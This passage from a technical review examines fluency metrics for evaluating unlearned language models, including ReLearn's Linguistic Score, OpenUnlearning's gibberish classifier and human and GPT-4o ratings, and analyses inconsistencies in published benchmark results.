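The scoring conditions must have differed from those under which the models wrote the answers. The original model had an average perplexity of 17.00 on TOFU's forget set, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1/17 per token. Yet its answers had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.98, so it was reproducing the reference answers almost word for word, which it could hardly have done with such low probabilities. The most likely explanation is that the scoring left out the question. Without the question, a model cannot predict that a sentence will begin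 with "Sanna Kaarina Laaksonen".

This would also explain how some perplexities could exceed 32,000, which is roughly the limit when a model scores its own output under unchanged conditions. Cong and colleagues define perplexity as the unlearned model's uncertainty about its answer given the question. But they report the same 17.00 for the original model, so the doubt applies to their figures too.

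### Results on KnowUnDo and TOFU

Xu and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on both datasets. They combined GA and NPO with one of two safeguards, either ordinary training on the retain set or a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on that set close to those of the original model. ReLearn instead trains the model on new answers that are relevant but deliberately vague.

GPT-4o rated the fluency and relevance of the answers from 1 to 5, and Xu and colleagues used the fluency ratings to check LS. The first table gives the results for KnowUnDo.

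| Method | Forget: perplexity | Forget: LS | Forget: fluency | Forget: relevance | Retain: perplexity | Retain: LS | Retain: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.60 | 0.15 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 7.46 | 0.16 | 4.99 |
| GA, retain-set training | 1.33 | 0.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 27.61 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| GA, KL penalty | 43.71 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 24.20 | 0.07 | 3.19 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 1.46 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 6.33 | 0.10 | 3.76 |
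| NPO, KL penalty | 27.08 | 0.09 | 4.65 | 3.49 | 19.32 | 0.11 | 4.75 |
| ReLearn | 13.23 | 0.13 | 4.94 | 4.10 | 7.18 | 0.17 | 4.99 |

LS tracks the fluency ratings well here. On the forget set, the three models with an LS of 0.09 or more have fluency ratings of at least 4.65, and the others have ratings of 1.20 or less. Perplexity alone would have ranked GA with retain-set training first. On the retain set, where damage is often partial, LS and the fluency ratings also rank the models nearly the same way.

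LS can respond to occasional loops as well as to total collapse. Suppose one in ten of the original model's answers became the word "at" repeated 128 times. Average perplexity would improve from 8.6 to about 7.9, but average Brunet's index would rise from 8 to 20, and LS would fall from 0.15 to 0.10.

In another KnowUnDo experiment, Xu and colleagues applied ReLearn to a model that NPO had damaged. LS rose from 0.03 to 0.11 on the forget set and from 0.07 to 0.14 on the retain set, so the score can also track a partial recovery.

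The results on TOFU, based on 200 forget-set and 200 retain-set questions, are much worse for the metric.

| Method | Forget: perplexity | Forget: LS | Forget: fluency | Forget: relevance | Retain: perplexity | Retain: LS | Retain: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.00 | 0.11 | 4.88 | 4.32 | 19.40 | 0.10 | 4.99 |
| GA, retain-set training | 2.84 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 7.10 | 0.03 | 2.05 |
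| GA, KL penalty | 2.85 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.89 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| NPO, retain-set training | ≥ 10⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 | 1.04 | ≥ 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.80 |
| NPO, KL penalty | ≥ 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.76 | 3.15 | ≥ 10⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.60 |
| ReLearn | 29.42 | 0.08 | 4.76 | 3.55 | 20.24 | 0.10 | 4.99 |

NPO with a KL penalty has the lowest forget-set LS in the table, ten million times lower than GA's. But GPT-4o rated its answers fairly fluent, at 3.76, and GA's almost completely unreadable, at 1.03. The same reversal occurs on the retain set. LS puts the GA and NPO models in the wrong order, though it still separates the original model and ReLearn from the rest.

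The misranking could affect both the LS column and which version of each competing method appears in the comparison. Xu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each competing method and reported the one with the best balance of forgetting, retention and LS.

The fluency ratings may also not come from exactly the same answers as the other scores. The current tables average three runs, and many values differ from those in the paper's first version. For example, the forget-set perplexity of GA with a KL penalty on KnowUnDo fell from 54.48 to 43.71. None of the GPT-4o ratings changed, so they may date from the earlier run. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the reversal on TOFU.

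### The effect of extreme perplexities

Judging by the tiny TOFU scores, Xu and colleagues must have averaged the perplexities first and then put the result into the formula. If they had calculated LS for each answer and then averaged, a single answer with a normal LS of 0.1 would have kept the average over 200 answers at 0.0005 or higher. The reported value for NPO with a KL penalty is 2 × 10⁻⁹, and with an average fluency of 3.76, it is hard to believe that none of the 200 answers had a normal score.

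An LS of 2 × 10⁻⁹ corresponds to an average perplexity of about 1.5 billion. A single answer with a perplexity of 300 billion would be enough to produce that average.

The extreme values could also be widespread. TRIAGE found that NPO could raise a model's perplexity on ordinary, readable text by thirty orders of magnitude. If the unlearned models scored their answers without the questions, many fluent answers might have had enormous perplexities. The median perplexity would distinguish the two possibilities, but Xu and colleagues report only averages.

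Calculating LS for each answer before averaging would limit the influence of outliers. One answer in 200 could then lower the average by no more than about half a per cent if the rest had similar scores. If most of the perplexities were extreme, this would not help, and an evaluator would need an undamaged scoring model.

Even moderate perplexities can distort LS for individual answers. The next table applies the formula to six answers that Xu and colleagues published with their component values. The LS values are this report's own calculations.

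| Model and answer | Perplexity | Brunet's index | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: how fans can contact an author | 7.43 | 8.34 | 0.160 |
| ReLearn: a vague, readable reply to the same question | 46.74 | 6.64 | 0.053 |
| GA: "at" repeated, same question | 1.22 | 128.0 | 0.023 |
| Original: another author's award nominations | 13.49 | 7.43 | 0.125 |
| GA: a few scraps of a reply, then "at" repeated | 2.09 | 35.89 | 0.073 |
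| NPO: a readable reply with one stray "at at" | 35.96 | 7.13 | 0.065 |

The GA answer about awards begins "Besides the at at the Venice Lux" and soon starts repeating itself. It gets a higher Linguistic Score than both the nearly correct NPO sentence and ReLearn's readable reply about contacting an author. The repetition lowers the perplexity enough to outweigh the worse Brunet's index.

### Division by zero in Honoré's statistic

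Honoré's formula fails if every word in a text occurs exactly once, because V₁ then equals V and the denominator is zero. This is common in short answers and affects every specimen except LOOP.

The values printed for individual answers suggest that Xu and colleagues replaced the 1 in the denominator with 1.1. For the 128 "at"s, the published formula gives 485.20, but the printed value is 441.09, which is 1.1 times smaller. The adjusted formula also matches the printed values for longer answers. ReLearn's reply about contacting an author has 24 words if the full stop counts as one. Of its 23 different words, 22 occur once, so the adjusted formula gives 2,215.0, as printed. The published formula would give about 7,309.

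With this change, a text with no repeated words has a statistic of 1,000 · ln N, which is 2,996 for FALSE. It makes the calculation possible but hardly affects LS, because Honoré's statistic has so little weight.

That lack of influence is fortunate, because the statistic can be higher for broken text than for correct text. One GA answer begins normally and then repeats a dollar sign and a question mark until it ends. Its Honoré's statistic is 1,934, compared with 1,744 for the original model's correct sentence. The few words before the loop occur once each, so they count as a rich vocabulary no matter how long the loop continues.

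A reply consisting only of newlines has a Honoré's statistic of 0 but a Brunet's index of 128. The 0 suggests that no words were counted, whereas the 128 may be a count of the newlines or a fixed penalty for blank text. LS cannot be computed for this reply alone because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. Averaging Honoré's statistic over all the replies before taking the logarithm avoids the problem unless every reply is blank.

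### Loops that LS misses

When a text only repeats one word, its score on Brunet's index worsens in proportion to its length, so short texts of this kind score well. The following values assume a perplexity of 2.

| Number of "at"s | LS |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 0.006 |

An answer of "at at" would score 0.43, almost three times the original model's score on KnowUnDo. The completely collapsed model's score of about 0.02 depends on the 128-token limit. If the limit were 20 tokens, a model that wrote only "at" would score about the same as an intact one.

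LS can also miss a long loop that repeats a whole phrase. Suppose a model repeats the twenty words of FALSE until it reaches 128 words. The text has a Brunet's index of 19.3, far below the 128 for a one-word loop. With a perplexity of 1.3, its LS is 0.13, again higher than the original model's score on TOFU. A repetition rate for four-word sequences would easily detect this loop.

In Xu and colleagues' results for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, LS ranked an almost unreadable version of the model above a fluent one. This failure may have a similar cause. After GA with a KL penalty, the model had a forget-set LS of 0.13, but GPT-4o rated its fluency 1.04 and its relevance 1.00. The ReLearn version had a lower LS, 0.08, but a fluency rating of 4.87.

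The collapsed Gemma model had a perplexity of 12.34, so its average Brunet's index must have been about 8, the same as for an ordinary sentence. Its answers cannot have been mostly full-length loops of one word. They may have been short loops ("at" repeated eight times also has an index of 8) or varied nonsense to which the damaged model assigned fairly high probability.

### Use in later work

Few researchers besides its inventors seem to have used LS. Cong and colleagues later adopted it, along with the rest of ReLearn's metrics, to test a method that trains models to prefer rewritten answers that omit the sensitive facts. They report high LS values as evidence of their method's linguistic quality.

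Some of their LS values cannot come from the published formula. On TOFU's retain set, their method scores 0.73 and two others score 0.70 and 0.72, but the formula's maximum is 0.6. This maximum holds for any logarithm base, and whether LS is an average over answers or a function of averages. A weighting method called GUARD (unrelated to Deng and colleagues' filter) scores 0.31 with an average perplexity of about 190 million. With that perplexity, Xu and colleagues' way of averaging would give about 0.00000002.

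By contrast, the results for the original model, GA and NPO on TOFU match those in *ReLearn* apart from rounding, so the column seems to mix two calculations. On the forget set, Cong and colleagues' method has an LS of 0.45 and the original model 0.11, but their fluency ratings are almost equal, at 4.93 and 4.88, so the higher LS is not good evidence of better writing.

The perplexity and LS values for DPO on TOFU are also identical to those for ReLearn on KnowUnDo, on both the forget and retain sets, which may be a copying error.

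LS and fluency ratings are also inconsistent in their other results. On KnowUnDo's forget set, NPO and RULE, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach refusals, both have an LS of 0.04, but GPT-4o rated NPO's fluency 1.55 and RULE's 4.84. When Cong and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their own method, its fluency on TOFU's forget set fell from 4.93 to 2.23, but LS fell only from 0.45 to 0.34. Removing the preference training instead gave a similar LS of 0.38 but a fluency of 4.70.

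## The gibberish classifier in OpenUnlearning

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories. If the categories include "clean" and "word salad", it can score an answer's fluency without a formula for vocabulary or repetition. Unlike the Linguistic Score, it does not require probabilities from the damaged model, and it scores every answer between 0 and 1, so one extreme value cannot dominate the average.

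*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code library and benchmark for comparing unlearning methods, uses a classifier to compute a score called forget fluency. This is the classifier's average score for a model's answers to forget-set questions. RWKU's fluency score leaves these answers out.

### From four classes to one score

In *Gibberish Detector*, Jindal (2021) offers the classifier as a way for chatbots and similar systems to filter out meaningless user input. It is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to sort English text into four classes.

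| Class | Meaning | Jindal's example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The words themselves mean nothing | "dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd djksdnfkff swq." |
| Word salad | Real words with no combined meaning | "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" |
| Mild gibberish | Errors in grammar or word choice obscure the meaning | "Madhur study in a teacher" |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | "I love this website" |

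The classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the four scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose that an answer with a grammatical slip has raw scores of 1 for clean, 3 for mild gibberish, 1 for word salad and −1 for noise. The probabilities are then 0.10, 0.78, 0.10 and 0.01. An evaluator who uses only the clean probability scores the answer 0.10, while one who adds the probability of mild gibberish scores it 0.88. Jindal suggests merging the classes to suit the application. Dorna and colleagues describe their score only as a prediction of whether text resembles gibberish, which doesn't specify whether mild gibberish counts.

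Jindal reports an accuracy of 97.36 per cent on validation texts. He names the training dataset but describes it only as a curated collection of various gibberish types. The accuracy is the same whether each text or each class counts equally, which suggests that the validation set had equal numbers of all four classes. If so, only a quarter of the texts were clean, and the classifier could have mislabelled up to about 10.6 per cent of them and still reached 97.36 per cent accuracy.

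Clean text rarely gets a perfect score. The classifier's average loss on the validation set was 0.076, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.93 for the correct class. An undamaged model that scores 0.93 may therefore have produced no gibberish.

Jindal doesn't state an input limit, but DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and his sample code cuts off longer texts. Gibberish that begins after the 512-token limit therefore doesn't affect the score. This could matter for essays or long continuations but matters little for one-sentence answers.

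### The AltPO measures

In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) proposed using this classifier on unlearned models. They tested AltPO, which trains a model to prefer invented but plausible answers to the ones it should forget. They had noticed that models with good TOFU scores often gave nonsensical answers or changed the name of the person in the question. TOFU's forget quality and Model Utility scores do not capture these faults, because forget quality uses the probabilities of prepared answers and Model Utility covers only questions outside the forget set.

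They also tried reference perplexity, as Gandikota and colleagues had done, but rejected it because it rewarded the repetitive nonsense that greedy decoding produced.

Mekala and colleagues introduced three measures of the answers to forget-set questions:

- Text cleanness is the average probability that an answer is not gibberish, according to Jindal's classifier.
- Cleanness indistinguishability applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the individual cleanness scores of the unlearned model and the retain model. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference between them.
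- Forget utility is the share of answers that GPT-4o mini, prompted as a judge, accepts as both coherent and consistent with the question.

The following table compares text cleanness with forget utility after unlearning 10 per cent of the authors in TOFU. GradDiff combines GA with ordinary training on the retain set, and IdkPO trains a model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". The results for the unlearning methods are averages over three runs.

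| Model | Cleanness, Llama 2 7B | Forget utility, Llama 2 7B | Cleanness, Llama 3.2 3B | Forget utility, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Retain | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GA | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| IdkPO | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| AltPO | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

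The two measures agree on the undamaged models and the worst cases. GA's good scores on Llama 2 come from a version that had not forgotten enough, with a forget quality of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

The two scores differ most for NPO on Llama 2, where cleanness is 0.72 and forget utility is 0.20. If the judge rejected 80 per cent of the answers, those answers must have had an average cleanness of at least 0.65. Some were probably clean sentences that used the wrong name for a person. The classifier cannot detect that fault because its input does not include the question. But NPO's printed sample answer is gibberish: "bHs she San's his el friend/li/g the link' link's".

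The size of this gap is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of loss functions, Mekala and colleagues list NPO with the same forget quality and Model Utility but a forget utility of 0.52 instead of 0.20. With that value, the rejected answers could have had an average cleanness as low as 0.42.

IdkPO on Llama 3.2 shows the opposite disagreement. The judge accepted 63 per cent of the answers, and it accepts only those it rates as coherent. Average cleanness across all answers was 0.46, so the accepted answers cannot have averaged more than 0.73, well below the averages for the undamaged models. Either the classifier was too strict or the judge was too lenient, but which one can't be determined from the averages.

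Cleanness indistinguishability is harder to interpret because it can detect differences unrelated to gibberish. On Llama 2, the original model had a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ with the 400 questions of the 10 per cent task, so it failed the test before any unlearning. Its p-value was 0.052 with 200 questions and 1.0 with 40. Larger samples make small differences easier to detect, and the original model's memorised answers may differ in style from the retain model's guesses.

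IdkPO shows the same problem on the smallest task. Its cleanness was 0.95, slightly above the retain model's 0.94, and the judge accepted every answer, but the p-value was 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. Similar refusals could produce this result because their scores would cluster more tightly than those of varied answers. A low p-value alone is not evidence of poor fluency, though it may still matter for privacy, since unusual answers could reveal that someone had removed information.

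AltPO passed the test on all three Llama 2 tasks, with p-values from 0.72 to 0.92. On Llama 3.2, its p-value was 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, although Mekala and colleagues write that all the trends on Llama 2 also hold there.

### Forget fluency in the ranking

Mekala and colleagues proposed average cleanness as a cheaper alternative to a language model judge, and OpenUnlearning adopted it as forget fluency. Its ranking compares eight unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 1B, using the task of forgetting 10 per cent of TOFU's authors. Each method gets three scores:

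- Memorization combines four measures of how well the model still knows the forget-set answers, inverted so that higher means more forgetting.
- Privacy combines four membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. Higher means closer to the retain model.
- Utility combines forget fluency with TOFU's Model Utility.

All the combinations are harmonic means, and so is the overall score. Before computing utility, Dorna and colleagues divide each component by the original model's value. If M and F are the resulting Model Utility and fluency,

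utility = 2MF / (M + F)

OpenUnlearning reports only the combined utility, not the separate fluency values. If neither component can exceed 1, the formula still gives a lower limit for fluency. For a given utility, fluency is lowest when Model Utility is unchanged (M = 1), where it equals utility / (2 − utility). The last column of the table gives this limit as a share of the original model's fluency, calculated from the published utility scores.

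| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Lowest possible fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
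| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.65 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the tokens to be forgotten. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to give answers such as "I don't know".

RMU ranks second, but its fluency is still very uncertain. Its utility of 0.61 could mean that its answers to forget-set questions are less than half as clean as the original model's and everything else is intact, or that the answers are as clean as before and all the damage is in Model Utility. A user would experience these two models very differently.

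A large drop in fluency can have little effect on the ranking, even though a harmonic mean penalizes low values more than an ordinary average does. The next table varies only the fluency, with Model Utility fixed at 1 and memorization and privacy fixed at SimNPO's scores.

| Fluency, as a share of the original | Utility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
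| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

If half of SimNPO's answers became complete gibberish, its overall score would fall only from 0.53 to 0.48, and it would drop to second place, still ahead of UNDIAL. The effect is small because the low memorization score dominates the harmonic mean, and because fluency is averaged with Model Utility before entering that mean.

Dorna and colleagues also rank the methods without the privacy score, and GradDiff then comes first with 0.87, ahead of AltPO with 0.76. They attribute this to GradDiff's excessive forgetting, which the privacy score would otherwise penalize. GradDiff would still come first, with 0.79, even if its fluency were half the original model's and its Model Utility were unchanged.

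Dorna and colleagues also used the harmonic mean of memorization and utility to choose which version of each method to rank, after trying 27 settings per method. Forget fluency therefore affects the choice of settings, which may explain why NPO does so much better here than in the AltPO experiments. NPO's fluency here was at least 97 per cent of the original model's, even allowing for rounding, whereas on Llama 3.2 3B Mekala and colleagues found a cleanness of 0.41, or 45 per cent of the original's. Mekala and colleagues had chosen their settings by forget quality and Model Utility, neither of which measures gibberish. The two experiments also differ in model size and in the settings tried, so the comparison is only suggestive.

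### A test of metrics that leaves out fluency

OpenUnlearning also tests the metrics themselves. To measure what they call faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without them, then checked how well each of 12 metrics distinguished the two groups. To measure robustness, they took about 400 unlearned models and checked whether the metrics stayed reliable after the models were compressed to 4-bit precision or briefly retrained on the forget set.

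Extraction strength had the highest combined score, 0.85. It measures how little of the correct answer the model needs before it can complete the rest. Exact memorization, the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, came second with 0.80.

Forget fluency is not among the 12 metrics. This makes sense because the test concerns knowledge, and a fluency score should not depend on whether a model has that knowledge. But the test therefore provides no evidence that the classifier recognizes gibberish from unlearned models. The robustness test also excludes models that lost more than 20 per cent of their utility, so it leaves out many of the models most likely to produce poor text.

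A suitable test would compare the classifier's scores with human labels for answers from several unlearning methods. Another test, based on the experiments of He and colleagues, would add repeated phrases to good answers and check that the score falls with each added copy. The comparison with GPT-4o mini in the AltPO experiments is a partial check, but GPT-4o mini was given a different question. The comparison also isn't independent of OpenUnlearning, since Mekala and Dorna led both projects.

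### Two applications from January 2026

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports fluency on TOFU after a model is trained to forget 5 per cent of the authors, and credits the metric to Mekala and colleagues. Its method, PALU, makes the model less certain at the start of each sensitive phrase and tries to leave ordinary words unchanged. PDU spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, while TPO, like PALU, concentrates on sensitive words.

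| Model | Fluency, Llama 2 7B | Fluency, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.856 | 0.852 |
| Retain | 0.889 | 0.886 |
| GA | 0.742 | 0.818 |
| GradDiff | 0.233 | 0.801 |
| DPO | 0.698 | 0.876 |
| NPO | 0.812 | 0.853 |
| SimNPO | 0.909 | 0.863 |
| PDU | 0.483 | 0.811 |
| TPO | 0.793 | 0.857 |
| PALU | 0.812 | 0.866 |

On Llama 2, the score clearly separates GradDiff and PDU from the rest. On Llama 3.1, all eight methods fall between 0.80 and 0.88, and five score at least as high as the original model. Many of these differences are probably too small to matter. If the scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 200 answers would have a standard error of about 0.018, six times the gap between PALU and SimNPO. The larger model may have been less prone to gibberish under these settings, or it may have had faults that the classifier misses.

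These values aren't comparable with those from the AltPO experiments. On the same 5 per cent task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Mekala and colleagues found a cleanness of 0.92 for the original model and 0.94 for the retain model. Both are about 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the values Zhai and colleagues found. Differences in the starting models, the generation settings or the treatment of mild gibberish could each explain the gap.

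SimNPO's score on Llama 2 also shows a problem with OpenUnlearning's scaling. Dorna and colleagues write that dividing by the original model's score keeps the results between 0 and 1, but SimNPO scored 0.909 and the original model 0.856, which gives about 1.06. Unless the calculation caps such values at 1, a fluency of 1.06 could hide a drop in Model Utility to about 0.94, because the combined utility would still round to 1.00.

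*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the classifier to the output of LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper's method, ViKeR, identifies which tokens reveal private facts by comparing the model's predictions for the target person with its predictions for photographs of unrelated people. The reported score is the average probability of the clean class alone, as a percentage. The table gives the scores for forget-set answers on MLLMU and CLEAR, two benchmarks of mostly fictional people.

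| Method | MLLMU, 10% task | MLLMU, 15% task | CLEAR, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 83.7 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| NPO | 89.9 | 50.8 | 94.2 |
| IdkPO | 94.4 | 92.1 | 93.3 |
| ViKeR | 95.4 | 93.2 | 93.0 |

The classifier score helps explain why GA scored 0 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people in the 15 per cent task. The unlearned model's cleanness was also 0.0, so it probably could no longer give a usable answer to anything. A model that had simply forgotten these people would be expected to score about 28 per cent, as the model did before it learned about them, which is roughly what guessing would give.

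Cleanness doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. On the 10 per cent task, IdkPO scored 91.7 for cleanness on questions about people whose details it should have retained, but the overlap of its answers with the correct ones fell from 49.7 to 5.7 per cent.

Cai and colleagues give no cleanness score for the model before unlearning, and that baseline matters for interpreting another of their experiments. They tested a version of ViKeR without the GA part of its loss. On questions about real people, its overlap with the correct answers was 20.1 per cent, close to the 22.6 per cent of the model before unlearning, but its cleanness was only 74.2. Plain GA had a lower overlap, 17.5 per cent, but a higher cleanness, 87.8. The model before unlearning may also have scored low on cleanness for these questions, perhaps because its answers were short or consisted mainly of names. If so, a rise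 in cleanness would reflect a change in the form of the answers, not better writing.

### Where the classifier may go wrong

By Jindal's definitions, SALAD is word salad, and FALSE, LEAK and REFUSAL are clean. Unlike word counts, a classifier that uses word order can in principle separate SALAD from FALSE. IdkPO's scores of 92 to 95 in several experiments suggest that short refusals usually pass.

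LOOP fits none of the class descriptions well, since none of Jindal's examples contains repetition. The results for GradDiff suggest that the classifier catches loops of a single word. GradDiff's printed answer ends with "Liter" six times in a row, and its average cleanness on Llama 2 was between 0.11 and 0.55, depending on the task. The classifier might still accept a loop of whole sentences. If a model wrote FALSE ten times, for example, each sentence would be clean on its own.

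Blank answers may also cause errors. The four probabilities must sum to 1 even when there is no text to classify. DistilBERT's tokenizer discards spaces and newlines, so every blank answer gets the same score, whatever its length. If that score is high, a model that returns only whitespace will appear fluent. An evaluator can check the score by classifying an empty string, or avoid the problem by counting blank answers separately.

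The classifier may score very short answers unfairly low, because Jindal defines clean text as a complete sentence. "Tartu" is a good answer to a question about a birthplace, but it isn't a sentence. This matters more for benchmarks such as MUSE, which often expects one-word answers according to Dorna and colleagues, than for TOFU, whose answers are longer. Names within full sentences seem to cause little trouble, since the retain models in the AltPO experiments scored 0.94 to 0.96 on answers about authors with names from many countries. The classifier could still mistake a bare list of names or book titles for word salad.

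The classifier is more likely to misjudge computer code and text in other languages, because it is meant for English sentences. It could score a correct program or a fluent reply in Estonian as noise. This could affect tests on WMDP, where reasonable answers to cybersecurity questions may contain code. Scoring the benchmark's own reference answers first would reveal most of these errors, because any low score for a correct, well-written answer must be the classifier's mistake.

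## Ratings by people and by language models

A gibberish classifier can only apply the categories it learned in training. People and prompted general language models can follow written instructions, so an evaluator can ask them to score fluency and relevance separately. Their scores depend on the instructions, the scale, and whether the rater sees the question as well as the answer. With human raters, it also matters whether they know which model wrote the answer and whether several people rate each answer.

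### ReLearn's three volunteers

Xu and colleagues asked three volunteers to rate answers from 1 to 5 for forgetting, relevance and fluency. They hid the models' names and averaged the volunteers' scores. For fluency, 1 meant incoherent text, 3 meant readable text with minor grammatical problems, and 5 meant precise and very readable language.

| Model | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
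| Original | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| GA | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 |

The original model's forgetting score is below the scale's minimum of 1, and its other two scores are perfect. Xu and colleagues may have filled in these scores as a reference point without collecting ratings.

The paper reports neither how many answers the volunteers rated nor how well they agreed. All nine scores for the unlearned models are multiples of 0.02, which is what averages of 50 whole-number ratings would give. If three people had each rated the same 50 answers, each score would average 150 ratings, and about two-thirds of the scores would end in an odd digit when rounded to two decimals. Judging only from this rounding, the volunteers may instead have divided the answers among themselves, in which case their agreement could not be calculated.

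The study confirms that people find the GA and NPO answers unreadable, which was expected because these models often repeat "at" 128 times. A rater who could only tell repeated words from a sentence would give nearly the same scores. The scores therefore can't show whether the volunteers, or any metric that agrees with them, would detect mild damage. Hiding the models' names also achieves little because the answers are so easy to tell apart.

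An average rating also doesn't show whether a few answers were badly damaged or more were slightly damaged. If ReLearn's 4.90 comes from 50 ratings, the answers lost five points in total. That could mean five answers with one small flaw each, or one answer that is a complete loop and another with one small flaw. The number of answers at each score would distinguish the two cases.

Direct comparison may be better at detecting small differences. In the ROME experiments on editing facts, volunteers who compared texts from two methods noticed a loss of fluency that n-gram entropy had not detected.

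### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts that get the same score from two raters. That share can be high by chance if most texts deserve the same score. Weighted kappa corrects for this:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the linear version, a gap of two points counts twice as much as a gap of one.

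Macocco and colleagues used this measure when they checked their fluency judge for steered models against human ratings. They divided the texts among themselves and rated them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced each text. Their fluency scores differed from the judge's on 184 of the 1,188 texts, by one point on 169 and by two points on 15, so the average difference across all texts was 0.17 points. The kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance would have given an average difference of about 0.44 points. On a shared set of 30 texts, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.82 across all the qualities they rated.

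Agreement is often lower when the texts are harder to tell apart. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), annotators rated the fluency of generated Estonian dialogues from 0 to 3, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.32). They found the dialogues logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed translated from English. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), two people rated each of 12 simulated medical dialogues. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree about which texts are better, was −0.13 for fluency. Twelve dialogues are too few for a firm conclusion, and raters can't agree on an order if all the texts are about equally fluent.

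The same problem affects ratings that cluster at the top of the scale. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average fluency of 4.53 out of 5 for its test sentences. Because correlations and kappa need some variation to be meaningful, it gives the share of ratings within one point of each other, 97.7 per cent. But that share would be 100 per cent if raters chose at random between 4 and 5.

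When a study mixes repetitive loops of text with good sentences, agreement will be high even among careless raters. To find out whether raters can recognize mild damage, an evaluator should calculate agreement on the readable answers alone.

### What GPT-4o was asked to rate

Most papers on unlearning that report ratings get them from a language model. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and several answers, and asked it to score each answer's relevance and fluency from 1 to 5 without explanation. They defined fluency as clarity, coherence and correct grammar, and instructed the model to penalize sentence fragments and formatting errors. They defined relevance as engaging with the question, and a high score did not require accuracy.

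The prompt includes a worked example about the ingredients of a Margherita pizza. An answer that lists the wrong ingredients gets 5 for fluency, which shows the judge that a false statement can be fluent. But the same answer gets 1 for relevance, which fits poorly with the instruction about accuracy. All three answers in the example get 5 for fluency, so the prompt has no example of broken text.

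The following table shows the scores that the five specimens should get from a judge that follows the instructions. These scores are predicted from the wording of the instructions, not measured. The last column uses the CRISP prompt, described below, which has a scale from 0 to 2.

| Specimen | Fluency, ReLearn prompt | Relevance, ReLearn prompt | Fluency, CRISP prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 1 | 1 | 0 |
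| SALAD | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| FALSE | 5 | 1 or 5 | 2 |
| LEAK | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| REFUSAL | 5 | low | 2 |

Both prompts should therefore produce correct fluency ratings for all five specimens. FALSE's relevance rating is uncertain because the worked example and the instruction about accuracy imply opposite ratings.

Results from Cong and colleagues show that one method can score higher than another for fluency but lower for relevance. On KnowUnDo's forget set, the refusal method RULE scored 4.84 for fluency and 2.12 for relevance, while their own method, D2F, scored 3.71 for fluency and 4.66 for relevance.

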